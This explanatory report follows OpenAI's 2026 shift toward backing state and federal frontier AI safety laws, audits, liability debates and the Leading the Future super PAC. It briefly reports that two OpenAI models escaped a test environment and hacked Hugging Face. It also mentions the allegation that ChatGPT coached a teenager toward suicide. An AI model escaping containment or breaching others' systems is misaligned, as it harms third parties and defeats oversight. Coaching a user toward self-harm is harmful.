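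### How matching state laws become a national standard

Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only question was what rules they would choose. If they copied each other, he said, they would in effect create "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level".

This can work because a developer usually releases the same model nationwide. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to have outside chemists test each model, and an auditor hired under Illinois law checks that the tests were done. People in Ohio benefit from the check even if Ohio has no such law. The company also saves money because it can write one framework and prepare for one audit. But if the company skips the test, Ohio's attorney general can't enforce the Illinois law.

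The laws don't have to be identical, because in practice the strictest large state sets the standard. California allows more time than New York and Illinois for reporting a critical safety incident, but a developer that wants a single procedure will use the shorter deadline.

Lehane said he had modeled the plan on data privacy. Technology lobbyists got nearly identical privacy laws passed in statehouses across the country, while Congress never passed one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, partly because they prevented people from suing over violations. The three frontier safety laws don't allow such suits either. Lehane answered that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, which could help reverse growing public opposition to AI. The privacy example also suggests that Congress may never act on its half of the plan.

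Lehane credited much of OpenAI's success in California and New York to the governors, who worried that their states would lose AI business if a law was too strict. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that no single stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. California, New York and Illinois all lean Democratic, and Lehane suggested that Republican states might emphasize children's safety more.

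### The June blueprint for Congress

The request to Congress came on 2 June, in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company argued that the three state laws showed enough agreement to serve as the foundation of a federal one. At a minimum, it wanted the federal law to include:

- evaluations of severe risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, and safeguards against them
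- published safety frameworks and transparency reports
- a yearly outside audit of each large developer's compliance
- reports of critical safety incidents
- security for the weights of unreleased models
- protection for whistleblowers
- enforceable consequences for companies that break the rules

OpenAI also wanted a permanent role for CAISI, the federal testing center. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate their most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

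If CAISI found that a model gave novices working instructions for making nerve gas, the developer could still release the model but would have to publish the finding and explain its response. This requirement is weaker than SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release if an unreasonable risk remained, but much stronger than OpenAI's voluntary scheme of March 2025. Victims could also use the published finding as strong evidence in a later lawsuit.

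With this framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other subjects, including youth protection, electricity and AI education. This was a better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which came with almost no federal rules. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new offer could be an acceptable deal if the details were good.

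### What OpenAI asked of the states in July

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, reduced the core of a state frontier safety law to three elements:

- a documented safety framework, with published risk assessments
- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits

Lehane warned that further additions risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He also argued that states should not manage major national security risks or run highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. OpenAI had made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024.

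Policy creep can be hard to tell from progress. Neither California nor New York required audits, so a critic could have called the Illinois audits creep too. Lehane instead wrote that the audits complemented the earlier laws.

### Massachusetts, and Anthropic's preference for stricter laws

The Massachusetts Senate passed a bill in July that went further than Illinois. It would require independent reviews of frontier models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt AI development. In late August, the bill still needed approval from the House and Governor Maura Healey.

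OpenAI supported the yearly compliance review that the bill also contained, which was like the one in Illinois, but objected to the more frequent reviews. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, argued that inconsistent rules would cause confusion without making anyone safer. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

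Comparing the Illinois audit to a car inspection makes the audit sound stricter than it is. A car inspector checks the brakes against the state's standard, while an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer kept its own promises. In the concert hall example, a Massachusetts evaluator could test the model in Portuguese and publish the result, even though the developer planned to test only in English.

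OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks legislators feared. That could happen if a developer waited for results or had to pull staff off other work. But the June blueprint also called for periodic technical assessments by outside organizations certified by CAISI, and those would take staff time too. OpenAI's main objection therefore seems to have been to a state requiring such reviews.

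Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It wants states to keep adopting stricter rules until there is a federal standard. That could also produce a national standard in practice, because a developer that offers one model nationwide has to meet the strictest state's rules. The standard would rise whenever a large state passed a tougher law. If states followed the advice OpenAI gave in Massachusetts, the standard would stay close to the Illinois level until Congress acted.

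Under OpenAI's approach, developers would not have to rebuild their procedures every year, and one state's badly designed rule would be less likely to affect everybody. The drawback is that Congress may take a long time to act while the models keep getting more capable.

### California: a stronger SB 53 and four more bills

On 21 August, the day after Ryan's article appeared, OpenAI asked California to go further than the other states. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

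The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in July two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule. The amendment would have made California's law less like New York's and Illinois's, at least until those states copied it, so OpenAI was evidently willing to accept some inconsistency for a rule it favored.

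On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813, on designating independent organizations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors
- SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening by companies that synthesize genes

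Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He added that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", a softer position than his July warning about policy creep.

All four bills had already passed the legislature, though. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of Lehane's post, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), so OpenAI's endorsement of those two probably made little difference.

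The earlier version of SB 813 included a liability shield. Lehane described the final bill only as a process for designating assessors, and The Star's report of the signing doesn't mention a shield either, so OpenAI's endorsement is not good evidence that the company still wanted one.

### SB 1119, which made companies liable

OpenAI was much more involved in SB 1119. Ann O'Leary, who had been Newsom's chief of staff before joining OpenAI, worked with the bill's authors. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the talks occasionally became heated. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

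OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the bill in a letter to Newsom on 28 August. O'Leary, who signed the letter, listed age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls, crisis support and limits on advertising among the provisions the company liked. She also expected later chances to "improve key provisions".

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. His family is suing OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

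Forlini reported that the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm content and emotional manipulation. O'Leary's August letter didn't mention this provision, which could increase OpenAI's liability. In April, OpenAI had also said nothing about a provision that would have reduced its liability.

Adam's Law may add less than it first seems to, because its phrase "reasonable measures" resembles ordinary negligence. Still, OpenAI's support for a bill that holds companies like itself liable is evidence against the idea that it opposes every such bill. That support is much weaker evidence of its position on liability for catastrophes, because Adam's Law concerns what chatbots do to their users and would not help a third party, such as a commuter gassed by a stranger.

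### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act two days after OpenAI's blueprint. The 269-page draft would give CAISI a budget of $100 million a year and require developers to hire licensed auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Unlike auditors in Illinois, they would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate.

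The draft would also preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate their deployment. Supporters said this was aimed narrowly at frontier safety, but Transformer warned that it might displace some child-safety laws without replacing them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft, as written, would do more harm than good.

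In July, Lehane called the work by Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward" and said many of the provisions were worthy of support, but he did not endorse the whole draft.

Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill would set duties for developers based on their size, including audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on it. In September Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned and wrote that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he named no bill.

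### What OpenAI has said about liability

| OpenAI text | What it asked for | On liability |
|---|---|---|
| June blueprint | A federal framework, then preemption of state frontier safety laws | No "blanket safe harbors" |
| July post | Matching state laws and federal testing | Not mentioned |
| August letter | Newsom's signature on SB 1119 | Not mentioned, although the law creates liability |
| September post | Mandatory federal rules and four California bills | Not mentioned |

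OpenAI has come closest to a general position in the blueprint, where it opposed "blanket safe harbors" and wrote that liability rules should still ensure accountability when severe harm occurs.

SB 3444's shield had conditions, so a supporter could have argued that it was not a "blanket" one. OpenAI rejected that shield in May, but the word "blanket" leaves room for a shield with stricter conditions, such as passing outside tests, or for a cap on damages. OpenAI also did not specify whether victims should have to prove negligence or recklessness, or whether they should not have to prove fault at all.

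If Congress granted the request for preemption, the victims of the concert hall attack would probably keep their claim, because ordinary negligence law isn't meant to regulate frontier AI. But a state law making developers strictly liable for chemical attacks might well count as regulating the same risks. Congress could then preserve existing liability while preventing states from adding to it, a possibility the blueprint doesn't address.

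Lehane addressed the subject indirectly in July, when he said he hoped stronger federal testing would prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Preventing a gas attack is better than compensating its victims, but the two don't conflict.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a clear position on liability for catastrophes by early December 2026. Meanwhile, it was contesting liability in the Raine case, where its lawyers argued that the teenager's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death, Lapowsky reports in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*. This defense is weak evidence about OpenAI's policy position, because a company can defend itself in one case and still favor a fair general rule.

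OpenAI also faced growing pressure from lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general announced suits against the company on 14 October. The attorneys general coordinated the suits and used long identical passages, so states were now copying one another's complaints against OpenAI as well as one another's safety laws.

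### Leading the Future

While OpenAI was praising state laws, a super PAC that its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund was working against them. As a super PAC, Leading the Future can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing from Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and others. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million that year, according to federal election records cited by Gizmodo.

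The group and its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws. The group also spent millions opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

On 1 June, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had made no donations to super PACs, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

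That post left out Lehane's role. He had advised on the group's creation, though an OpenAI spokesperson later told Transformer that he was not currently involved. Lapowsky cited a report that Lehane still advised the group informally. In a May text to Transformer, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had given any money.

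Leamer may have been treating Brockman's donation as OpenAI's, which would explain the contradiction without anyone lying about the accounts. But the money can influence legislators whether it came from Brockman or OpenAI. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. If so, an office might hear that OpenAI supports audits and still assume that the company's real view is the super PAC's.

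The super PAC's position also changed. Build American AI backed SB 315, but only after it had passed, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* noted. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, despite the money it had spent against Bores. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had opposed both bills.

### Why the strategy changed

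Forlini called OpenAI's new approach a "180-degree change". In 2025 Lehane described a federal moratorium on state AI laws as a sign of how seriously Congress took the issue, and promised to take direction from Congress. By September 2026 he wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". OpenAI said it changed its approach because AI had become much more capable, which is a plausible reason. The best evidence for a real change is that the company asked for duties that would burden it, including yearly audits and monitoring of models still in training.

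The Hugging Face incident helps explain the request about training, but not OpenAI's support for SB 315, which came two months before it. Public opinion is a better explanation for that support. In May, only weeks after the criticism of SB 3444 began, Lehane said in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) that he feared the rising risk of AI being unpopular.

OpenAI's staff were also unhappy. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by July, seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that favors tighter safety rules. AI researchers are hard to replace, so a company has good reason to listen to them.

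More skeptical observers think OpenAI is pursuing preemption by another route. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, describes reverse federalism as the backup plan after the Trump administration struggled to get preemption through Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's support for state laws, the super PAC's campaign against them and the company's request for federal rules are consistent because all three are about "who holds the pen".

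The skeptics are right that OpenAI still wants preemption, which it openly requests in the blueprint. Stan's argument is harder to test because every large company wants to help write the rules that apply to it, and Anthropic also negotiated over SB 1119.

The Illinois audit requirement also increased the concessions needed to secure preemption. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Before SB 315 passed, Obernolte had been offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. Transformer judged that this offer was no longer tenable and any federal deal would now need third-party audits. If OpenAI had wanted preemption with the fewest concessions, it would have done better to keep audits out of the Illinois law.
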